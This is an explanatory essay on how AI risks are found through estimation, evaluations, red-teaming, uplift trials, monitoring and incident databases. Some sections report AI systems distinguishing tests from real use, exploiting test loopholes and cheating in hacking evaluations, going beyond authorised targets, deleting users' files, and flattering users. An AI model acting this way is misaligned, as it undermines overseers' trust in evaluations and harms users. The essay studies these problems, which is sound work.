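The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is still 100. Yet the teams have missed 322 hazards, nearly eight times as many as the estimate implies. Because both teams found mostly easy hazards, the overlap is good evidence of how many easy hazards exist but almost no evidence of how many hard ones do.

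The estimate becomes more reassuring as the teams become more alike. If they had trained together and read the same published list beforehand, they might have 24 hazards in common instead of 12. The estimated total would then be 50. They would have listed 46, apparently leaving just four to find, although they would have found fewer hazards than before.

It therefore helps to choose teams with different backgrounds and keep them apart until they finish, but teams that are too different can make the estimate too high. A team of chemists and a team of fraud investigators might have only three hazards in common, giving an estimate of 400, mostly because they looked in different places. Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. If one team writes "copies a relative's voice" and the other writes "pretends to be family", a strict judge might count them separately. Two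 such decisions would reduce the overlap from 12 to 10 and raise the estimate from 100 to 120. Even with independent teams and perfect matching, chance gives the estimate of 100 a standard error of about 19.

When teams have similar training and read the same reports, as safety teams at AI companies often do, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. Two runs of the same language model would be an especially poor pair of teams because they would tend to list the same hazards and miss the same ones, so the estimate might be barely higher than the number already listed.

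## Finding risks by testing: evaluations, red-teaming and trials with people

Once a model exists, a developer can check some of the guesses in its threat profiles. If two analysts disagree about whether the model can write a convincing fake letter from a bank, they can ask it for one and show the result to a bank clerk. The developer still has to decide which dangers to test for, how hard to look for them, and what to conclude if the tests find none.

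### Three ways to test the same letter

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do a task. For the bereavement fraud, a tester might switch off the model's safeguards, have it write 200 letters and count the letters that bank staff mistake for real ones.

Red-teaming tests whether an adversary can get a model to produce harmful output, usually with its safeguards on. It would reveal little about the bereavement letter, because the chatbot writes it in response to an ordinary request. It is more useful for requests that a model should refuse, such as those for help with a weapon.

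A trial with people measures whether participants with access to a model achieve more than those without it. Researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of 200 volunteers, ask all of them to write a fake letter from a bank, and compare how many readers each half deceives. If the volunteers without the chatbot did just as well by copying letters from the web, the model would add little to this fraud, however good its letters were. Trials therefore come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they are slow and expensive.

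Researchers often call these trials "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a more exact description that names the AI system, the outcome, the participants and what they are compared with. This is good advice because a change in any of the four could change the result.

### A trial in a laboratory

Chatbots have outscored experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. To see whether such scores carry over to practical work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers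 randomly assigned 77 participants to use chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. But because only nine people completed the tasks, the trial could also have missed a large effect. The result is compatible with chatbots cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

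The chatbot group made somewhat more partial progress than the internet group. At growing cells, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned one, so it deserves less weight. The chatbots of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help, though both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

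Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied planning instead of laboratory work. Non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some participants had the model from the start, and others had only a search engine. A further group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the extra time could explain some of any improvement between the two days.

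The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools for only one of the four kinds of weapon. A capability evaluation that graded only the instructions would have led to concern about more of them. Both trials measured only part of what an attacker would have to do. Someone with a good plan or laboratory skills would still have to make a weapon and use it.

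### Finding a danger and failing to find one

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, such as write working malware. However, it doesn't show that the ability will lead to harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that cheap early tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have worded the request badly, given the model too little time or left out a tool it needed. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that includes industrial equipment. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on the network's ordinary IT systems. Its failure therefore revealed very little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

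A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when its tests are inconclusive. OpenAI's highest level of hacking danger, called Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. It delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The article described the model as having reached critical abilities, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI had treated the lack of proof that the model was safe as a reason to wait.

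### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a test without failures can exclude. If a model fails at a rate *p*, and each trial is an independent random draw from the model's real uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is roughly 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 trials:

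highest plausible failure rate: 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

failures a day at a million uses: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show this. More trials help only in proportion to their number:

| Random trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
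| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Test results like this are a useful guide to the risk of bad advice about painkillers, as long as the test questions resemble the ones patients ask. They don't protect against someone who chooses their words deliberately. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a safeguard every time. A tester who tries 3,000 random wordings has about a 74% chance of finding none that work, and could then correctly report that fewer than 0.1% of wordings do. But a fraudster who finds one that works can reuse it and succeed on every attempt.

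Red-teamers also choose their words deliberately, so they are more likely to find that wording than someone who samples at random. But if they find nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because their attempts were not a random sample. The strength of that evidence depends on their skill and persistence, which nobody has a formula for measuring.

Refusal rates should be read with the same caution. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to get past its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. The share of successful attempts therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, but this improvement applies only to the attempts that OpenAI tried. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for finding wordings that get past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems across many requests.

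### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from a small test by estimating each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A chatbot's answers vary, so a request that it refuses today might succeed once in 10,000 repetitions. A tester can estimate this probability by repeating the request many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer.

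With many requests, much of the risk comes from the few that have the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go. They first convert each probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Then they consider the score that only one request in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records, gives reason to expect a straight line for large *n*:

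ln(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

The researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the ten highest scores in their test. They then put in a larger *n*, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability.

The formula looks forbidding, but it describes a simple pattern. If the highest probability is written as one in 10<sup>*k*</sup>, then *k* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of this table, so that *k* falls from 6 to 4. Multiplying by two thirds again gives the forecasts in the last two rows:

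| Number of requests | *k* | Chance that the most dangerous request succeeds in one try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who had seen no harmful answers in 1,000 requests would therefore have reason to worry about 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some of the others were far off. Across all test sizes, the average error in forecasting the most dangerous request was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers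 false confidence.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. This version needs many repetitions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such small probabilities with fewer repetitions, by steering a model towards harmful answers so that these appear more often, then correcting for the steering.

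The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same mixture as the test requests, only in greater numbers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that people may put a model to new uses. They also forecast to at most about a thousand times the size of their test, whereas a developer with 1,000 test requests and a billion real ones would have to forecast to a million times. As with forecasts of a model's abilities, somebody has to name the behaviour before it can be forecast.

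### Testers stop sooner than attackers

A red team of ten people working for two 40-hour weeks spends 800 hours on a model. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spent an hour a week trying to defeat its safeguards, together they would spend 1,200 hours a week, and they could tell one another what worked.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines say that a developer may lack the infrastructure or unusual expertise available to an attacker. Even a developer with the same resources would often have to stop short of a fully realistic test, because it might involve making a dangerous substance or hurting real people.

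Testers also limit how much computing a model can use. AISI's standard hacking tasks allow a model 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Its larger simulations allow up to 100 million, and AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the lower limit understates what models can do. AISI keeps it to compare new models with old ones, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for the tasks to measure them. The limit is reasonable for studying a trend, but it makes the tests a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

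### How quickly "cannot" goes out of date

AISI's larger simulations are called cyber ranges. Each one is an imitation of an organisation's network, which a model has to break into step by step. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results from April to December 2026 changed quickly:

| Reported in | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
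| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

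About a month after testing found that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a later version of the same model completed it. A developer that tested an early version and released a later one under the same name could similarly underestimate what the released model can do.

In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its cyber ranges had no active defences. It then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to take control of the range's research network, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. AISI's standard tasks limit a model to 2.5 million tokens, which would cost about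 $6 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real company in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. The result is strong evidence that the models can attack a hardened network by themselves, but weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against one with alert defenders.

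A model's top score so far may not be its limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in another test, from September, the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, but none in the highest category, "Elite". Less than three months later, AISI reported the model's success on Zero Energy. The two tests used different targets, so the results don't conflict. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the September test that well-protected systems were safe from the model.

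AISI's measurements of shorter tasks give a rough idea of how long a finding that models can't do a task might stay true. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a developer whose model can complete one-hour tasks could expect models to complete four-hour tasks after two doublings, or about nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, so nine months may be too long. The estimate for the longest tasks is also based on only six tasks, so any forecast from it is uncertain.

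The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that models' hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer that has only tried to improve a model's programming therefore still needs to repeat its hacking tests. If it releases the model's weights openly, it may discover the new ability only after it can no longer withdraw the model.

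### Models that recognise a test

Testers assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

Tests contain many clues about who is running them. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

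Loopholes in a test can instead make a model seem more capable than it is. For example, a model may find the answer to a hacking problem in a file that the testers forgot to remove. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers can catch some of this by reading the record of what a model did, not just its score, but the record of one long run can fill many pages.

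Even without deception, two tests of similar conduct can give opposite impressions. After AI exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised activity more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations of supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

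Both results may well be correct, because the model may avoid the particular kind of overreach that OpenAI tested without being more restrained in general. OpenAI's result of zero is reassuring about repeats of the Hugging Face incident, but it is weak evidence that the model will behave well in other situations.

### Looking without a list

Most of these tests start with a named danger, which lets testers repeat them, compare models and set a limit in advance. Testers can instead give people a model and let them look for anything that worries them. In 2022 Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attempts by crowd workers to get harmful answers from its models, with the workers free to choose what sort of harm to look for. The answers they got ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. The data was useful for training, but most of it fell into categories that a safety team could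 have listed beforehand.

Some of the clearest surprises have come from tests designed to measure something else. AISI was measuring hacking ability in July 2026 when models took action against real people and organisations. OpenAI was testing whether GPT-6 Astra could exploit recently published flaws when the model found two that nobody had known about, according to SecurityWeek. In the Zero Energy test, AISI gave the models a goal but no method, which allowed behaviour that a test with one correct route could hardly have revealed. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which Zorz reports no earlier AISI range had led models to do.

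These cases show that open-ended testing can uncover new behaviour, but not how often it does, because testing that finds nothing is seldom reported. All of them concern what a model does when left to work on a task, which testers can watch directly. None revealed a new purpose that a person might have for a model, such as writing to bereaved families. Testers are probably worse at finding new purposes, because they have to imagine the needs of criminals or lonely people, which they don't usually share. Recruiting former fraudsters or bereavement counsellors might help, but a developer would first have to suspect that their experience was relevant.

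Developers also have to weigh a tester's vague worry against numbers, as OpenAI did with expert testers' doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Exploratory testing will often produce such worries, because a tester who finds something unexpected has no prepared questions to measure it with. A developer could decide beforehand to delay the release for a few days when this happens, while someone writes the questions. A few hundred conversations in which users proposed bad ideas would probably have been enough to measure GPT-4o's flattery.

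## Finding risks by watching real use

Testers find it hard to imagine what criminals or lonely people will want from a model. After its release, these people start using it, and others can observe what they do instead of having to imagine it. Harmful use is still difficult to notice, because few people see both the conversation and the harm.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few trusted customers, then to a larger group, then to everyone. Bengio and colleagues point out that this leaves more ways to respond if people misuse the model or it does unexpected harm. The developer sees how each group behaves, and staff recognise a new pattern as a risk when they think it is serious enough to delay the next stage.

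A small trial mainly reveals common problems. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a misuse that nobody has thought of. A trial of 20,000 conversations would have an 18% chance of including an example. A million conversations would include about ten, though someone would still have to recognise them.

The first users are also unusual, because a developer that picks trusted customers tries to exclude fraudsters. This stage is therefore better at finding accidents than misuse. It is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill, and it can miss harmful behavior that people enjoy, as OpenAI's trial of its flattering April 2025 update did. Wider access is often more informative. OpenAI did not learn how many people wanted to use GPT-3 to advertise dubious medicines until it had customers.

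### What a provider can see

Companies that run chatbots use software to search conversations for signs of trouble. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that when OpenAI's software detects someone planning to hurt others, human reviewers read the conversation and can tell the police if they see an imminent threat. This kind of software finds new examples of dangers the company already looks for, but new kinds of danger are found mostly by luck, when a reviewer notices something else in a flagged conversation.

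A company has to keep conversations for a while to find patterns that run across them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic therefore kept data for 30 days. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Under a new arrangement, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches them, and warnings go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

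This should work well for a bank when a thief is using its password, but it changes who learns about a new kind of misuse. If three banks each receive one odd warning, each may dismiss it, and nobody will see all three unless the banks talk to one another or to Anthropic.

### Grouping conversations instead of reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations that nobody had specified beforehand. A Claude model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. A second program groups similar answers. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into broader ones, which staff can explore on a map. In ordinary research, staff see these summaries but not the conversations, and the tool discards any group with too few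 people in it.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category. Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49.

Clio also uncovered a spam network that nobody had been looking for. One large group of conversations contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and an ordinary business might ask for keywords too. A few authorised employees investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. Spam was already a known misuse, but this was a new form of it that could be detected only by noticing the similarities between accounts.

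For safety work like this, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check because rare misuse would otherwise be missing from the results. A small number of staff can also trace a group back to its accounts. If a misuse makes up one conversation in 100,000, a sample would need about five million conversations to reach a minimum group size of 50. Analyzing that many would cost only about $2,440 at Clio's 2024 price, but the examples might still end up inside a much larger group. Fifty letters to bereaved families, for example, would look a lot like other formal correspondence. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove a pattern is absent.

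Clio can also reveal mistakes in other detectors. Anthropic's detectors had been flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% of them, or about five, contained requests that broke its election rules. This suggests that such requests are rare among ordinary users, but a propagandist needs only a few conversations to do harm if each one produces a hundred articles.

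Researchers can use the same kind of analysis to look for harm that nobody intends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of severe vulnerability in about one user conversation in 300, and signs that a user's view of reality had become distorted in 0.048%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 conversations with signs of distortion daily. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried little of this risk, so a sample dominated by programmers would have looked much safer.

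Outsiders can now use the tool too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes studies by three research groups, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received only grouped results. Anthropic reports any rule violations that appear in such results to its safety staff. But a badly worded question can make a risk appear where there is none, and nobody using the tool for research can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question in the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a mistake in the wording had made the descriptions misleading.

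### The privacy objection

Monitoring puts users' privacy at risk even when it works. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that people confide symptoms, legal plans and moments of distress to systems that feel private but are not covered by anything like a doctor's or lawyer's duty of confidentiality. EFF, an American digital rights group, calls chat logs tempting targets for the police and argues that officers should always need a warrant to get them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests.

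A company that reads a threat also has to decide what to do about it. According to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), OpenAI knew about a Canadian woman's conversations and considered reporting her months before she committed a mass shooting, and it later faced questions about why it had not done more. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic did report a user, a Florida woman who then faced a felony charge for violent statements she had made to Claude. Most people who write about violence are not planning any. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions fiction, history, politics, fear and anger as other reasons. Real attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who are not planning violence, and some of those people might stop confiding in anyone.

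Technical methods can reduce the intrusion, but each can also hide misuse. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes examining only the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages. This makes sense for flattery, because the danger is in the reply, but the bereavement fraudster received a courteous letter that would look harmless on its own. *Urania* (2025) summarises conversations with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the result. This means that a single conversation revealing a new misuse would also barely change the result.

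Clio offers no such guarantee. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the outside researchers' results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from invented patients' chats in a local copy of Clio. They dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic considers extracting data this way possible but impractical.

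### Reports from users and the press

When users complain, the provider can see the harm and the conversation together, which monitoring rarely allows. If enough people describe the same problem, staff can write a test for it. Users also complain publicly, as they did when ChatGPT began praising absurd business plans. But complaints can miss fraud, because fraudsters don't report themselves and victims may not know to complain about a chatbot. The families who answered the bereavement letter didn't know that one wrote it.

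The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, many of them from the news. Members of the public and experts submit reports, and editors give each incident a number. Anyone can read the entries, though they rarely include the conversation or the developer's records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents that the database gained between February and April 2026:

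| Main type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud with fake media | 22 |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 |
| Errors in legal, official and journalistic documents | 10 |
| Chatbots and companions, including self-harm | 9 |
| Policing and other public institutions | 7 |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 |
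| Agents and workflow software | 7 |
| Hacking and malicious automation | 5 |
| Exploitation of gamblers | 3 |

A database helps people recognise a risk by collecting similar accidents in one place. In one of the agent incidents, Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. On its own this might have seemed like bad luck, but other agents had reportedly deleted a company's production database and the contents of a user's entire drive. Atherton identified a cluster of such failures. Journalists may then report such findings, as *The Guardian* did with Atherton's earlier analysis of deepfake fraud.

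The numbers are a poor guide to how often each harm happens. Atherton had been searching news from south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. That search added several fake medical advertisements from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria. Searching Indonesian news for a few months would have produced a different table.

### Are more incidents intentional?

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the whole database into the categories of the AI Risk Repository. It classifies about half of the incidents as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest category, mostly because of fraud. Failures and limitations of AI systems are the second largest. MIT found that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to poor capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or pictures now account for about half of all incidents.

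The share of incidents caused by failures can fall while the number rises. If failures caused 60 of 100 incidents in one year and 100 of 400 a few years later, their share would drop from 60% to 25% even though they caused 40 more incidents.

Press coverage also favours intended harm. Before an incident reaches a newspaper, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and interest a journalist. Suppose that a fake celebrity advertisement and bad drug advice hurt equally many people. With some invented probabilities for the three steps, the shares that reach the press would be:

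fake advertisement: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.72%

bad drug advice: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01%

The database would then contain 72 fake advertisements for every case of bad advice. The rise in AI fraud is probably real, since convincing fake video has become much easier to make. But the tracker's figures don't show that half of the harm from AI is intended, or that well-meant use has become safer.

The automatic sorting also adds some uncertainty. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers' agreement with each other on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All the models did well on cause, which includes intention, but four agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. After the researchers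 rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human standard on all five sets of categories, but they had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to test them.

The human standard is also rather easy to reach. MIT compared each model with the answers the reviewers settled on after discussion, but compared the reviewers only with each other. Suppose two reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten, then settle the other four by taking two answers from each reviewer. Each reviewer then matches the final answers on eight. A model that matches seven would beat the standard of six but do worse than either reviewer.

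### The chance that the next case is new

A record of incidents can also give an idea of what is missing from it. Suppose that investigators have 200 reported cases of misuse, and that 8 of them are each the only one of their type. Good's method, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next report will be of a new type:

8 ÷ 200 = 4%

To see why, suppose that one of the 200 reports, picked at random, had arrived last. It would have been a new type only if none of the other 199 resembled it, which is true of 8 of the 200.

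The estimate can quickly go out of date when a new model comes out or fraudsters change their methods. For example, if 6 of the 8 unique cases are among the latest 50 reports, then 12% of recent reports were of a type seen only once, and the 4% estimate is probably too low.

It also describes the next reported case, which may be quite unlike the next real one. Suppose one real case in ten belongs to types that nobody ever reports, such as a fraud its victims don't notice. If the estimate holds for everything else, the chance that the next real case is of an unrecorded type is:

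0.1 + (0.9 × 0.04) = 13.6%

Collecting more reports would not reveal this problem, because the hidden types would never appear among them.

The most awkward problem is deciding what counts as a type. Each of Atherton's eleven types has at least three incidents, so the method would put the chance of something new at zero. But every incident differs from the others in some way, such as the victim, the country or the product on sale. If each incident counts as its own type, the estimate is 109 ÷ 109, or 100%. It might be more useful to call a case new if existing safeguards would have missed it. The bereavement letter would then be new to a bank that checks only emails, although it is otherwise an old-fashioned fraud.

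### The Collingridge dilemma

People can learn from incidents only after they happen, and by then the technology may be hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. In the early years of the motor car, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Decades later the effects of cars on cities were obvious, but people had already built suburbs where it was hard to live without a car.

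Collingridge wanted people to keep the ability to correct their mistakes rather than try to forecast better, and most replies to the dilemma build on this idea. Gradual release lets a developer learn while few people depend on a model. Reversibility lets a developer undo a release, as when OpenAI started withdrawing its flattering update after three days. But undoing a release can distress users who have become attached to the product. One incident Atherton lists involved a user who spent more than 20 hours a week with a ChatGPT "boyfriend" and grieved when its memory of their conversation reset.

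Resilience means limiting the damage from unforeseen misuse. Bengio and colleagues recommend several independent layers of defence, some outside the model, such as controls on the materials for biological weapons. If three layers each stop 80% of attempts and fail independently, 0.8% get past all three. If any trick that defeats one layer also defeats the others, 20% get through. Bengio and colleagues add that layered defences may help less with systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, where there is no single attempt to stop.

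Of these responses, only resilience still works fully for a model anyone can download. A developer can first offer the model through its own website and watch how people use it, but a criminal who wants to avoid being watched can wait for the download. After that, the developer can't see how people use the model or take it back.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned with how hard a technology becomes to change, whereas here the evidence itself can be out of date by the time it arrives. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that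 rate, a year-long study of incidents would describe models that could complete tasks only about a sixth as long as the latest models can.

Faster reporting would help, and some laws now require it, but it can't resolve the dilemma for harms that nobody can undo. A bank can refund a few families who have lost money and change its security checks before the next letter arrives. But a disease engineered to spread might kill many people before anyone filed the first report.

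## How law and standards treat uses that nobody listed

Product safety law requires a manufacturer to consider, before any harm happens, what its product is for and how else people are likely to use it. A company that sells dining chairs knows that customers will sometimes stand on one to change a light bulb, so it can't excuse a chair that collapses by saying that chairs are for sitting on. But it needn't make the chair safe for someone who saws off two of the legs. When a product has no particular purpose, it is much harder to decide which uses the manufacturer should consider.

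### What the law calls misuse

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) relies on the same two ideas. It defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, usually the developer, and the provider's instructions and advertising help determine that purpose. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

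This definition does not require a bad motive. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers an assistant to advise people about their own medicines, and a customer asks it how much ibuprofen to give her limping dog. Ibuprofen can poison dogs. She only wants to help, but her question is misuse in the Act's terms. It is also foreseeable, because many pharmacy customers have dogs.

The bereavement letter is harder to classify. If the chatbot's website advertises help with letters, the fraudster used it much as advertised, unless the provider's terms forbid fraud. A provider can therefore turn a use into misuse by forbidding it, without making it any less likely. The word "foreseeable" matters because without it, a provider could ignore any use it had forbidden.

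### Why purpose was a poor basis for regulating models

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems mostly by what they were for. It banned a few purposes, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as ranking job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest. A company that sold software for ranking applicants could look up its duties in a list.

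The developer of a chatbot could not name a single intended use, because the same model writes poems and ranks applicants. If the law treated every model that could rank applicants as high-risk, its strict duties would apply to nearly all general-purpose models. If it went by the uses a developer advertised, the developer could avoid those duties by advertising no specific use. The law could also hold the company that uses a model for a high-risk purpose responsible, but that company may know little about how the model works.

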